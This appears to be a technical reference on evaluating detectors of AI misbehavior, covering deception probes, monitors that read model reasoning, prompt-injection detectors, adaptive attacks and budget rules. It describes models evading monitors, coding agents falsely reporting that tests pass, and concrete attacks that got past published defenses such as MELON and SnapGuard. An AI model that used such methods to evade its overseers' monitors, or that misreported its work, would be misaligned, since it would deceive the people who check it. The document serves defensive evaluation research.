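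Evading a monitor doesn't prove that a model has reasoned about it. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, discuss a model that learned to summarize loan applications. Its rewards favored applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The model learned to convey the bias in summaries that got past the monitor. It might have planned this, or training might have given it a habit of describing some applicants more harshly. Smith and colleagues think the habit is more likely because the task was narrow, but the summaries alone don't show which explanation is correct.

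An experiment could help distinguish a habit from training from a response to the monitor. The evaluator gives the agent the same failing tests under three sets of instructions: one states that a probe will check the report, one states that nothing will check it, and one doesn't mention checking. A habit from training should produce much the same reports each time. If the agent makes false claims only when it believes nobody is checking, it is using information about the monitor.

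OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra could evade monitors that read its written reasoning, mostly in adversarial evaluations. In these evaluations, OpenAI instructed the model to avoid detection, which gave it a motive to evade and revealed that a monitor existed. The result shows that the model can evade such monitors, but not how often it would try without being asked. In this reference's terms, the finding is conditional on the model having a reason to evade. It isn't a stress test, because the model used only its ordinary output.

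How much this qualification matters depends on the monitor's purpose. If the monitor is meant to catch everyday faults in a mostly well-behaved model, a failure that appears only under instruction may matter little. If it is meant to guard against a harmful goal learned in training, the developer can't assume that the model has no motive to hide its behavior, so evaluations that supply a motive are the relevant test. They might underestimate the risk, since a model instructed to hide something may try less hard than one pursuing its own goal.

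According to OpenAI's fuller report, quoted in the LessWrong forum post *Astra is hard to monitor*, the model's reasoning contains less incriminating information on standard evaluations than that of earlier models. This makes the model harder to monitor whether or not it is trying to hide anything. All these results concern monitors that read text, so they are weak evidence about an activation probe.

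### What counts as a deceptive case

It is harder to identify valid cases for a deception detector than for the cyber probe, because the same false sentence can be a lie, a mistake or part of a story.

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind want detectors to catch strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief to achieve something. They argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception. An opossum that plays dead misleads predators by reflex, and a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may be doing something similar. A detector that works on strategic lies might not detect such reflexes, and vice versa.

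Role-play also makes it harder to tell whether a model is being dishonest. In one prompt from the MASK benchmark, the model plays a secret service agent covering up a security breach, and the President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that it was, but surrounded its answer with descriptions of its own posture and steady voice. The benchmark would label this dishonest, but it reads more like fiction, and a novelist who wrote the same scene would not be lying. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who was most likely to have written prompts like these, it often guessed an AI safety researcher or an engineer.

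A prompt may also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. If the instructions had convinced Gemini, its claim to be Qwen was false but sincere. A label based on the model's answers in another conversation would count the claim as a lie.

Researchers disagree about whether a detector should ignore role-play. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) count a statement as a lie if it contradicts the model's answers as an ordinary assistant, even when the model is playing a conspiracy theorist. They argue that users receive the same false content whatever the model's motive.

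Their definition suits the test-claim probe fairly well, because a user who believes the tests passed may release broken software whether the agent was scheming or had picked up a bad habit. Smith and colleagues also see practical value in detecting specific harmful behavior, and they point out that an agent's actions can contradict what it says.

A false report can be an honest mistake. If the agent misread the log and believes that the tests passed, its activations may contain no sign of a lie for a probe to find. An evaluator should therefore record what the agent had seen when it wrote each false report. A probe that catches 90% of false reports when the agent saw the tests fail, but 20% when it misread the log, may detect lies well and still miss many false claims about tests.

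### Probes that pass on staged lies

Because spontaneous lies are rare and hard to label, researchers usually stage them. A leading example is the probe in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), which Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues trained by giving a model the same true statements under instructions to be honest and under instructions to be dishonest. They then tested it on more elaborate scenarios, including one in which a model acting as a stock trader can hide from its boss that it used inside information. A reproduction of the probe in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reads layer 22 of Llama 3.3 70B and uses 1,000 ordinary answers to set the threshold.

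The probe reportedly caught at least 96% of deceptive answers at a false positive rate of 1%. However, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found an apparent error in the published code. The code set the threshold using individual token scores pooled across all the harmless answers, although the probe judges each answer by its average score. When the researchers set the threshold using average scores too, the probe caught only 73.2% of deceptive answers. The original threshold must therefore have flagged more than 1% of harmless answers.

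*Liars' Bench* (2025), by Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, tests detectors on a wider range of lies, some caused by the model's prompt and others by its training. This type of probe performed near chance in many settings, according to Cooney and colleagues' summary of the results. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) notes that detectors often fail to generalize from one type of lie to another, particularly when the transcript alone doesn't reveal the lie.

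Some of the benchmark's labels are uncertain. In an early version of one test, a user says that a correct answer to a multiple-choice biology question will help him make a weapon, and the test counted a wrong answer as a lie. When Smith and colleagues ran this version on Gemma 3 27B, the model frequently gave a wrong letter and then told the user that it was deliberately disrupting his plan, which is hardly an attempt to deceive him. The benchmark's creators have since revised the test.

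Cooney and colleagues tried to build trained liars with better evidence of what the models believed. They made 13 model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a known fault. One acts as though every user is female. Asked to translate a sentence into French, it uses feminine endings, but if the user asks whether it knows their gender, it denies it. The researchers kept only lies where the model's written reasoning showed the hidden belief. They compared these with lies that models told because a prompt had induced them to:

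| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier using answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so 0.5 is chance. The Goldowsky-Dill probe barely beat chance on this measure, but its AUROC of 0.75 means it still tended to score lies higher than honest answers. Part of the failure therefore came from a threshold that was wrong for these models.

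The drop could come from the training or from the kind of lie, so Cooney and colleagues also prompted models without that training to tell the gender lies. The Goldowsky-Dill probe again performed near chance, which suggests that it can't detect this kind of lie whether the model is trained or prompted to tell it. The "did you lie?" probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted lies, so the training probably caused its drop.

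An LLM judge that read the models' written reasoning did best on the trained lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. But the researchers had chosen the cases by looking for the hidden belief in that same reasoning, which gave the judge an advantage. Any attempt to verify lies has a similar problem, because a lie that no available method can recognize never gets into the test. Cooney and colleagues also did not train any model to evade the detectors, so even the poor results came without adversarial pressure.

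### What the probes had learned instead

The probes may have failed because they had learned something that merely accompanied lying in their training data. Von Klinski and colleagues tested this by having three models answer factual questions both as ordinary assistants and as characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Most of the earlier probes separated the true answers from the false ones well. But a probe could do this by recognizing the character's instructions, because every false answer came after them and no true answer did.

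The researchers then put the true answers after the same character instructions. On Llama 3.3 70B, the AUROC of the Goldowsky-Dill probe trained on instructed honesty and dishonesty fell from 0.862 to 0.438. The AUROC of a version trained on role-play fell less, from 0.941 to 0.819, and that of a probe trained on DolusChat, where truthful and false answers share the same instructions, hardly changed.

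In another test, the model had to answer "What is 7+6?" in square brackets. The true answer used round brackets instead, while the false answer, 11, used square brackets as instructed. Nearly all earlier probes had an AUROC below 0.4 on Llama, so they usually rated the false answer as more honest than the true one. The only exception did badly on most of the other tests.

A coding agent could easily face the same situation. Suppose a project's instructions require every report to end with "All tests pass", and the agent adds the line even though a test failed. The report is false, but the agent followed its instructions, so a probe that had learned to detect disobedience would miss it.

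Von Klinski and colleagues built a better probe by adding training examples in which the model's instructions required the false answer. It had an AUROC of 0.976 with the shared character instructions. It also scored perfectly on tests like the one with brackets, but they had designed its training data with those tests in mind, and they expect that other misleading patterns remain. On Gemma 4, the "did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on those tests but had an AUROC of only 0.171 with the shared character instructions.

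Spontaneous lies may make better training data than instructed ones. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), probes trained on spontaneous deception were almost perfectly accurate on instructed deception. Probes trained on instructed deception did worse on spontaneous deception, and probes meant to identify the type of deception did no better than chance. If this holds for coding agents, a developer who trains the test-claim probe on agents told to lie may get good results on staged cases but miss many of the false reports users receive.

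### Finding real false reports

To see whether this has happened, an evaluator needs false reports that the agent wasn't asked to produce. The evaluator must find them by re-running the tests for a random sample of the agent's reports, because a sample of flagged reports would leave out the false ones that the probe missed.

Such a sample can take a lot of work to collect. Of the coding sessions described earlier, 1.8% contained severe overselling of results. If false test claims are about as common, an evaluator has to check roughly 2,200 sessions to find 40. Instructing an agent to make 500 false claims is much easier, but the two sets may give very different results. Suppose the probe misses 25 of the 500 staged reports and 18 of the 40 real ones. The evasion rates are 5% and 45%, but pooling all 540 reports gives 8% because most of them are staged.

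## Choosing attacks from simple to adaptive

After fixing the threat model, the starting cases and the budget, an evaluator chooses which attacks to run. It makes sense to start with the cheapest and pay for expensive ones only if the detector withstands those. If the cyber probe misses most plain requests in a new setting, the evaluator doesn't need to hire experts to learn that it is weak.

### Five tests in order of effort

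| Test | What the evaluator does | If the detector misses many cases | If it catches nearly all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| New settings | Runs unmodified misbehavior of kinds missing from the training data | It will fail in ordinary use, even without an attacker | It copes with those settings, but may still fail against an attacker |
| Known attacks | Applies a fixed library of published or recorded attacks | Anyone who can copy an attack can evade it | Copying these attacks doesn't work |
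| Generic search | Runs a standard program that keeps altering each case | An attacker with a tool and enough queries can evade it without understanding it | This program failed at this budget |
| Adapted search | Redesigns the search around the way this detector works | An attacker who has studied the detector can evade it | The evaluator's best ideas failed |
| Human experts | Pays skilled people to attack it | A skilled person can find a way past it | These people failed in the time they had |

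One successful attack is enough to show that a detector isn't robust under that attack's threat model, because an attacker needs only one way past it. When an attack fails, the result is evidence only about that attack, so the claims in the last column are modest even for human experts.

Much of the recent evidence comes from research on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or other text that an AI agent will read. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detectors of such instructions, covers new settings and known attacks of six fixed types, with every detector's threshold held constant. By design, it excludes attackers who adapt to the detector, so even a perfect score would show only that those six types don't work against that detector.

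LLM judges can also withstand known attacks but fail against attacks found by search. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, attacked a judge that Alibaba Cloud offers to customers. Standard attacks had little effect, but optimized text with a long string attached raised the judge's scores substantially. This judge graded answer quality, but a judge prompted to look for misbehavior may have the same weakness.

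In most automated searches, a program proposes altered cases, scores the results, and uses the best attempts to propose more. In a version from *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark for web-browsing agents, one component identifies why an attempt failed and another rewrites it, until the attack works or the attempts run out. The feedback doesn't always help. In early experiments by Kramár and colleagues, ten rounds of adaptation did no better than ten independent first attempts.

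A generic search can also fail because the attack program is poor. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) found that the only adaptive attack program they could reproduce from public code rarely succeeded, even against an older generation of models. Their own attacker, a group of AI agents that shared notes about what they had tried, succeeded against models that had done well on public tests. An evaluator with only the public program might have concluded that prompt injection was solved.

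Knowledge of the defense can make the same search stronger. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked MELON, a defense that runs an agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a request for a summary. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, MELON flags the action as caused by injected text. Without any information about MELON, the search succeeded 76% of the time with one model. With a full description of MELON, it quickly found text that caused the action only in the real run, and its success rate rose to 95%.

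### Twelve defenses that had looked strong

MELON was one of 12 defenses that Nasr and colleagues attacked. Three added instructions to the model's prompt, three trained the model to resist attacks, and four were separate detectors. The other two, including MELON, relied on a check that the attacker wasn't supposed to know about. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses.

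The researchers used four families of attack:

- *Gradient attacks* calculate which tokens to change. The researchers used them against only one defense and consider them unreliable for text.
- *Reinforcement learning* trains a language model to write attacks by rewarding its better attempts.
- *Search* has a language model rewrite earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries per scenario.
- *Human attackers* competed in an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

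The researchers chose the attacks they expected to work best against each defense instead of running every attack on every defense. For example, one defense trained a model to ignore injected instructions. Its developers reported that a fixed set of attacks succeeded 2% of the time, but the search-based attack succeeded 96% of the time.

These percentages shouldn't be used to rank the defenses. Nasr and colleagues followed the test procedure in each defense's own paper and added some benchmarks, and they warn that the numbers aren't necessarily comparable across defenses. A defense that attacks beat 71% of the time may have been tested on harder tasks than one they beat 96% of the time. The study's main finding is that the original tests were too weak.

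The four separate detectors are the closest to the cyber probe. The researchers tested all of them on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an assistant handling messages, travel and office work. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the assistant, the results were:

| Detector | Fixed attack succeeds | Search succeeds | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% |
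| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% |

An attack counts as successful only if the detector misses it and the assistant obeys it, so these success rates can be lower than the rates at which attacks evade the detector. The row without a detector provides a baseline by showing how often the assistant obeys the attack when nothing screens it. Compared with that baseline, PromptGuard and Model Armor barely reduced the success of even the fixed attack.

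PIGuard did better. It stopped the fixed attack completely, and the median successful search needed 46 queries instead of 13. But the assistant completed only 39% of its users' tasks with PIGuard, compared with 74% without a detector. Nasr and colleagues say it is unclear whether detectors like this would still resist attacks once tuned to an acceptable false positive rate.

The search also received each detector's confidence score, which a real service might not reveal. Contest participants didn't know that a defense might be running, but they still produced hundreds of successful attacks on the detectors. Many of the texts that got through could pass for routine office instructions. A threshold strict enough to catch them would also have flagged many more harmless texts.

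People and the search both attempted 29 of the scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favors the people, because hundreds of them could attempt a scenario that the search attempted only once. Three participants tried all 29. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. An evaluator who hires a single expert may therefore find fewer successful attacks than an automated search would.

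The share of contest entries that succeed is a poor measure of how well a detector works. On one task with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of entries succeeded without a detector and 23.8% succeeded with PromptGuard as the detector. PromptGuard is unlikely to have helped the attackers. The contest rewarded the shortest working text, so people who had found a working text probably kept submitting shorter versions of it, which would raise the share of entries that succeeded.

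### A comparison with ten tries per page

The 800 queries in that study are more than many attackers could make. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compares static and adaptive attackers under a much tighter limit. The attacker controls a pop-up on a web page and tries to get an AI agent to download a file, enter a password or grant a permission. The pop-up looks like an ordinary notice, and its harmful destination doesn't appear on the screen.

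The static attacker uses a fixed pop-up and doesn't know about the defense. The adaptive attacker knows how the defense works but doesn't have its parameters, and can test each page on the defended agent at most ten times, including the test of the original version. After each failure, a language model revises the pop-up's wording and the page's appearance. The researchers then ran each selected page three more times, so a page that had worked once by luck could still fail.

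They tested agents that see only screenshots and agents that also receive a list of the page's buttons and fields. The table shows how often the agent did what the attacker wanted before the defense stopped it:

| Defense | Static, with page list | Adaptive, with page list | Static, screenshots only | Adaptive, screenshots only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3% | | 92.0% | |
| SnapGuard | 15.9% | 80.6% | 24.3% | 78.3% |
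| WARD-2B | 87.0% | 92.0% | 91.5% | 96.1% |
| DeAction | 70.4% | 74.1% | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| Average of all defenses tested | 81.4% | 92.0% | 78.2% | 91.9% |

The main result, which the averages hide, is that the adaptive attacker made by far the biggest difference against SnapGuard, a detector that inspects screenshots and had looked much stronger than the others. Most defenses had already failed against the static pages, so the attacker had little left to gain against them.

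SnapGuard succeeded on the static pages because of a trivial feature, the plain borders in many screenshots. These triggered its check on visual complexity, which raised nearly all its alarms. The adaptive attacker could change the page's background, and so probably didn't have to disguise the harmful request any better. An evaluator who had asked why SnapGuard flagged the static pages might have predicted its failure against the adaptive attack without running a search.

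Static results also depend heavily on which attacks are in the library. When Zhang and colleagues tried older pop-ups that openly stated what the attacker wanted, several defenses reduced the attack success rate to nearly zero. The new pop-ups were also static, but they hid their purpose and got past most of the defenses.

The researchers then retrained WARD-2B, a detector that classifies page content, on their attack pages. The attack's success rate fell to zero, but the detector now flagged 38.9% of harmless pop-ups for one type of agent and 76.7% for the other, up from 1.1% for both. The rates before retraining match those for the static pages, so the zero success rate was apparently measured on attacks much like those in the training data. Evaluators should treat a retrained detector as a new one and start again from the first test with new cases.

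*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) shows how a comparison of static and adaptive attacks can mislead. On one small model, the highest success rate against each defense averaged 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. But the static figure comes from 420 cases, while the adaptive figure comes from 40 that the researchers, to save money, selected because they were vulnerable. That selection may account for some of the difference. An evaluator who can afford only 40 adaptive cases should also report the static result on the same 40.

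### Difficult attacks and likely attacks

The five tests are in order of how much work they take, which is a poor guide to what real attackers do. The contest pretext described earlier takes almost no skill, while a gradient search for odd tokens takes a lot of skill and also needs parameters that an ordinary user doesn't have. Each result therefore needs its own realism grade:

| Attack on the cyber probe | Test | Grade for an ordinary user |
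|---|---|---|
| False contest pretext | Known attacks | Documented |
| Published activation edit | Known attacks | Stress test |
| Rewording guided only by refusals | Generic search | Feasible, if a trial through the live service works |
| Search using the probe's exact scores | Adapted search | Conditional on access to those scores |

The adaptive attacker in the pop-up study could also see SnapGuard's internal measurements, and succeeded 80.6% of the time with that access. The static attacker, who needed only control of a pop-up, succeeded 15.9% of the time. Neither figure estimates how often an attacker would succeed if they could observe only whether the agent obeyed.

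Attacks by humans can also be unrealistic. Contest participants could watch the assistant's reasoning and actions as it processed their text, which someone who plants instructions in an email usually can't do. If the evaluator gives experts extra information to save time, the grade has to account for it.

New settings matter most for the test-claim probe, since every new agent or type of project creates one. A program that rewords false reports until the probe misses them can approximate an agent trained on the probe's score, but the result applies only if the agent is trained that way. Human experts would be more useful for designing tasks that tempt the agent to lie than for writing false reports, because the reports they write have little bearing on the activations of an agent that writes its own.

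### Telling a robust detector from a failed attack

If an attack rarely succeeds, either the detector is robust or the attack is weak. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a cycle in which researchers proposed defenses for image classifiers and adaptive attacks then broke them. These attacks broke ten detection methods in one study and thirteen defenses in another.

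The thirteen defenses are the more instructive case because most of their developers had tried to test them properly. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that almost no defenses were tested with adaptive attacks in 2017, but nearly all were by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues still got past all thirteen defenses they examined. Developers had often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defense without considering how to adapt it to the new one. The successful attacks used only well-known tools and were consistently simpler than those in the papers that proposed the defenses.

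*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* gives a checklist for catching bad attacks. Several of its checks can be adapted to the cyber probe:

| Check | Expected result | Likely fault if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the budget from 200 to 2,000 prompts | The evasion rate rises or stays the same | The program loses its best attempts, or the runs differ by chance |
| Give the attack the probe's parameters | It does at least as well as without them | The gradients are misleading |
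| Let the attack use published jailbreaks | It does at least as well as the fixed library | The program discards old attacks that work |
| Let the attack remove the harmful request | It almost always gets below the threshold | The search or the scoring code is broken |
| Attack a deliberately weak probe | It succeeds easily | The attack doesn't work on anything |

Most of these checks rely on the fact that an attacker can ignore extra resources, so having them can't make his best attack worse. Suppose a white-box attack, which uses the probe's parameters, fools the probe in 20% of cases, and an attack without them fools it in 35%. Then the best white-box attack must succeed in at least 35% of cases, and something is wrong with the one that was tested.

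When an attack fails, the cause is often poor gradients. One of the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues studied kept only the largest values in each layer, so tiny changes to an image made the output jump and the gradients became useless. They found that attacks using only a model's scores or decisions sometimes worked better on such defenses.

Even a perfect search can fail if it optimizes the wrong objective. Suppose the cyber probe flags a conversation when any token scores above 0.9, but the attack minimizes the average score. The attack could reduce the average from 0.3 to 0.05 in every conversation and still leave one token in each at 0.99, so the probe would still flag them all. Tramèr and colleagues found this kind of mismatch in many of the original evaluations.

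The check without restrictions is the easiest to misread. If the attack can delete the harmful request, it should soon produce harmless text, and the probe doesn't flag nearly all harmless text. Those cases don't count as evasions and only confirm that the attack can lower the probe's score. If it can't lower the score even without restrictions, we can't conclude anything about the probe from its failure on valid cases.

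An adaptive attack that does worse than a static one is another warning sign, because the adaptive attacker could have copied the static attack. *AutoDojo* (2026), an automated benchmark for prompt-injection defenses, sometimes reports such results. The blunt static command works better against weak defenses than the subtler text the search produces. Against strong defenses, the adaptive attack sometimes does worse because the search must report new text, even if an old attack worked better. The paper acknowledges that a more resourceful attacker might do better than its search.

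Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, got a similar result with Progent, which uses fixed rules to decide what an agent may do. Progent reduced the success rate of static attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an adaptive attack written by hand succeeded 2.6% of the time. Progent may well be harder to beat than a learned detector, because persuasive text can't change a fixed rule. But the researchers tried only one adaptive template on one small model, and they say the result is consistent with robustness but doesn't establish it.

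The evaluator should count a request as evaded if any of the attacks succeeds on it, because reporting only the best single attack can underestimate the attacker. Suppose the library evades the detector on 20 of 100 requests, the search does so on 30, and 10 requests are counted in both totals. The best single attack has an evasion rate of 30%, but an attacker who can try both reaches 40%, though his budget then has to cover both attacks.

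An attack can also appear to succeed when it hasn't. Nasr and colleagues found that one of their attackers had learned to repeat the target phrase many times, which raised its score without revealing much about the defense, so they checked their successful attacks by hand.

Passing every check doesn't prove that a detector is robust. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* warns that its list of checks is neither necessary nor sufficient, and that a completely ineffective defense could probably pass it.

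### When to stop

The evaluator should set the whole budget before the first attack. Otherwise, a developer can stop while the evasion rate is still low, or a rival can continue until it is high. The evaluator can stop early if the detector has clearly failed, but should then report the evasion rate as a minimum.

When the budget runs out, the evaluator should check whether the success curve has flattened. Narisetty and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic for attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, in coding tasks. The attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. Between ten and a hundred attempts, each doubling added about nine percentage points, so the curve was still rising and an attacker who made 200 attempts would probably have done better. The curve might still look flat on a graph, because each extra attempt in that range added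 only about a third of a point.

A rule based on doubling is therefore safer. For example, the evaluator might decide in advance to call the curve flat if the last doubling of the budget raised the evasion rate by less than two percentage points. If the curve is still rising, the evaluator should report that, because the final evasion rate depends on the size of the budget.

A flat curve may mean only that one attack method has reached its limit. The search by Nasr and colleagues usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, yet human attackers succeeded in every scenario that both they and the search attempted. The researchers suspect that extra queries would help more in several parallel searches than in one long search.

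The final check is therefore to bring in a team that didn't build the detector and hasn't seen the earlier attacks. The team should receive a full description of the detector, the same constraints and its own budget. Nasr and colleagues similarly recommend that companies tell human attackers about every defense in the system.

The team has to make new attacks, because replaying old ones, even those written by people, only tests known attacks. Kurakin and colleagues describe human attacks as close to exhausted on some models because attacks carried over from a public contest succeeded less than 1% of the time. Those rates don't show how often the same people would succeed if they could attack those newer models directly.

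Suppose the first team's curve for the cyber probe flattens at 20%, and a fresh team then reaches 35% with the same number of prompts. The evaluator should report at least 35%, add the new attacks to the library, and hire another team if the budget allows. If the fresh team finds nothing new, the 20% is more credible, though it still applies only to attackers with the same budget and knowledge of the probe.

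## What unrealistic perturbations can and cannot show

Even an evaluator with a large budget can try only a tiny share of the prompts that an attacker could write. Unrealistic perturbations seem to offer a way around this problem, because a program can edit a probe's input activations in a fraction of a second, and nobody has to write a prompt or check whether the chatbot's answer would help a criminal.

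Evaluators and developers hope to draw several conclusions from such tests:

- A detector that withstands a wide range of unrealistic changes will also withstand realistic ones.
- A detector that fails against unrealistic changes will fail in use.
- Training a detector on unrealistic examples, which are cheap to make, will protect it against realistic attacks.

None of these follows from the test result alone.

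### Passing a test that covers more than attackers can do

If a broad test covers every realistic change, and no change it covers gets a case past the detector, then no realistic change does. This argument is valid, so its conclusion can be false only if one of its premises is.

An evaluator can sometimes guarantee that the set of changes allowed in a test contains every realistic one. Suppose a test of the cyber probe gives the attacker the probe's parameters and lets him write any prompt of up to 8,000 tokens. That set includes every prompt an ordinary user could send under the same limit, so a probe that caught all of them would be safe from ordinary users too. But nobody can check every prompt, so the evaluator learns only that a search found none that evaded the probe. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper et al., 2025) points out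 that there are vastly more strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe.

With a linear probe, the evaluator can calculate the shortest activation edit that stops the probe from flagging an input, so the test doesn't rely on a search that could fail. But the edits up to some fixed length may not include the changes that real prompts cause, because a long document can move the activations much further than the test allows.

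### A linear probe and a score of 3

Suppose a linear probe flags any case with a positive score, and a request for help with a cyberattack scores 3. The probe's list of weights, $w$, has length 2. A change that moves the activations by a distance $r$ lowers the score by

$$\lVert w \rVert \, r \cos\theta = 2r\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the movement and the direction that lowers the score fastest. The cosine is 1 for a movement straight in that worst direction and 0 for one at right angles to it, which leaves the score unchanged. Here are four changes, with invented figures for the two real prompts:

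| Change | Distance | Cosine | Fall in score | New score | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst edit of length 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| Shortest edit that removes the flag | 1.5 | 1 | 3 | 0 | No |
| Rewording | 5 | 0.1 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| Long harmless context | 40 | 0.1 | 8 | −5 | No |

If the evaluator tests only edits of length 1, the probe passes, because even the worst such edit leaves a positive score. But the probe fails on the long context, because that context produces a shift 40 times as long as the test allowed, even though only a small part of the shift is in the worst direction.

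The probe fails if the evaluator allows activation edits of length 1.5, but it still catches the rewording. The rewording moves the activations more than three times as far as the edit does, though mostly in directions that don't affect the score.

Enlarging the test until it includes the long context wouldn't help much. Edits of length 40 could lower the score by 80, so the probe would fail on every request that scored 80 or less. Nearly every useful probe would fail such a test, so the results couldn't be used to tell good probes from bad ones.

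The cosine matters as much as the distance. If activations have 4,096 dimensions, a random movement typically has a cosine of about ±0.016 with any given direction, so a random movement of length 40 would change the score by only about 1.25. To lower the score by 8, the long context has to move the activations fairly consistently towards a lower score. This may happen because pages of harmless code make the whole conversation look harmless.

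An attacker can also choose among rewordings. If the average rewording has a cosine of 0.1 but the attacker finds one with a cosine of 0.3, the score falls by 3 and the detector no longer flags the text. Averaging over many rewordings would hide this.

An evaluator who wants to rely on a test that limits the size of its edits to the activations should run the chatbot on a sample of real rewordings and long prompts, and measure how far each moves the activations. If any moves them further than the test allowed, the test didn't cover every realistic change, and passing it doesn't guarantee robustness to realistic attacks. If none does, it is more plausible that the test covered every realistic change, but an attacker may still write a prompt unlike any in the sample.

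### Failing a test that no attacker could run

To conclude that a detector will fail in use, an evaluator needs to know that a real adversary can produce a case the detector misses, and that the misbehavior still succeeds in that case. Fooling the detector with an activation edit doesn't establish either.

The proof by Mishra and colleagues concerns only exact matches, so a prompt that scores below the probe's threshold may still exist. The evaluator can look for one by searching for text that moves the real activations towards the edited ones. If the search finds a prompt that gets past the probe and still gets the attacker useful help, the evaluator has a real attack and no longer needs the edit as evidence. Until someone finds such a prompt, the result from edited activations is a reason to investigate, and the evaluator shouldn't report it as an evasion rate for users.

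Whether an adversary can make the change also depends on how the company provides the model. *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for testing how well models keep their safeguards when someone alters them, treats weight changes as a present danger for open-weight models, which anyone can download. It notes that cheap training methods make such changes increasingly accessible. But someone who runs the model himself can simply leave out the cyber probe.

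If a company lets customers fine-tune its model (train it further on their own examples), a customer could change the activations that a given prompt produces, though only by choosing training examples. The company still runs the model and may still run its probe. A change to the weights that would be a stress test if adversaries could only type prompts may therefore be feasible for a fine-tuning customer.

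### Training on cheap examples

Developers often try to make a detector more robust by adding attacks to its training data. Realistic attacks can be slow to produce, so unrealistic ones would be more convenient if they worked equally well. A detector trained on unrealistic attacks will probably learn to catch them, but only experiments can show whether it also learns to catch realistic ones.

*On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* compared training on unrealistic attacks with training on realistic ones, using seven datasets from three domains. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues trained separate copies of each classifier on equal numbers of the two kinds of examples, then attacked all the copies with realistic methods.

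For text, the unrealistic attack misspells important words, turning "poorly executed comedy" into "pKorly executed comedy". The realistic attacks, TextFooler and PWWS, replace words with synonyms. For network traffic, the unrealistic attack is PGD, a standard gradient method that changes features freely. The realistic attack, FENCE, keeps features consistent with each other as it changes them. For Windows malware, the realistic attack is AIMED, which alters the program file itself and runs each new version in an isolated environment to check that it still works.

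The realistic attacks took between 3.8 and 22,650 times as long per example as the unrealistic ones. The gap was smallest for text, where PWWS took 0.57 seconds and a misspelling took 0.15, and largest for malware, where AIMED took 45.3 seconds and PGD took 0.002. At those speeds, making the 1,500 malware examples for retraining would take about 19 hours with AIMED and 3 seconds with PGD.

The table shows the percentage of realistic attack examples that each classifier labelled correctly:

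| Dataset | Realistic attack | No attack training | Trained on unrealistic examples | Trained on realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | TextFooler | 5.5 | 9.3 | 17.7 |
| Film reviews | PWWS | 12.2 | 19.6 | 27.5 |
| Offensive tweets | TextFooler | 11.6 | 19.2 | 43.2 |
| Offensive tweets | PWWS | 18.5 | 28.0 | 45.0 |
| News topics | TextFooler | 16.1 | 17.3 | 26.1 |
| News topics | PWWS | 32.4 | 39.9 | 45.7 |
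| Neris botnet | FENCE | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Rbot botnet | FENCE | 84.9 | 100 | 100 |
| Virut botnet | FENCE | 70.8 | 100 | 100 |
| Windows malware | AIMED | 76.3 | 76.8 | 95.2 |

For text, training on misspellings helped a little, but training on realistic examples, made with synonyms, always helped more. The gap was widest on offensive tweets, at 24 percentage points, and training on four times as many misspellings didn't close it. Even with the realistic examples, every text classifier still got most of the attacks wrong.

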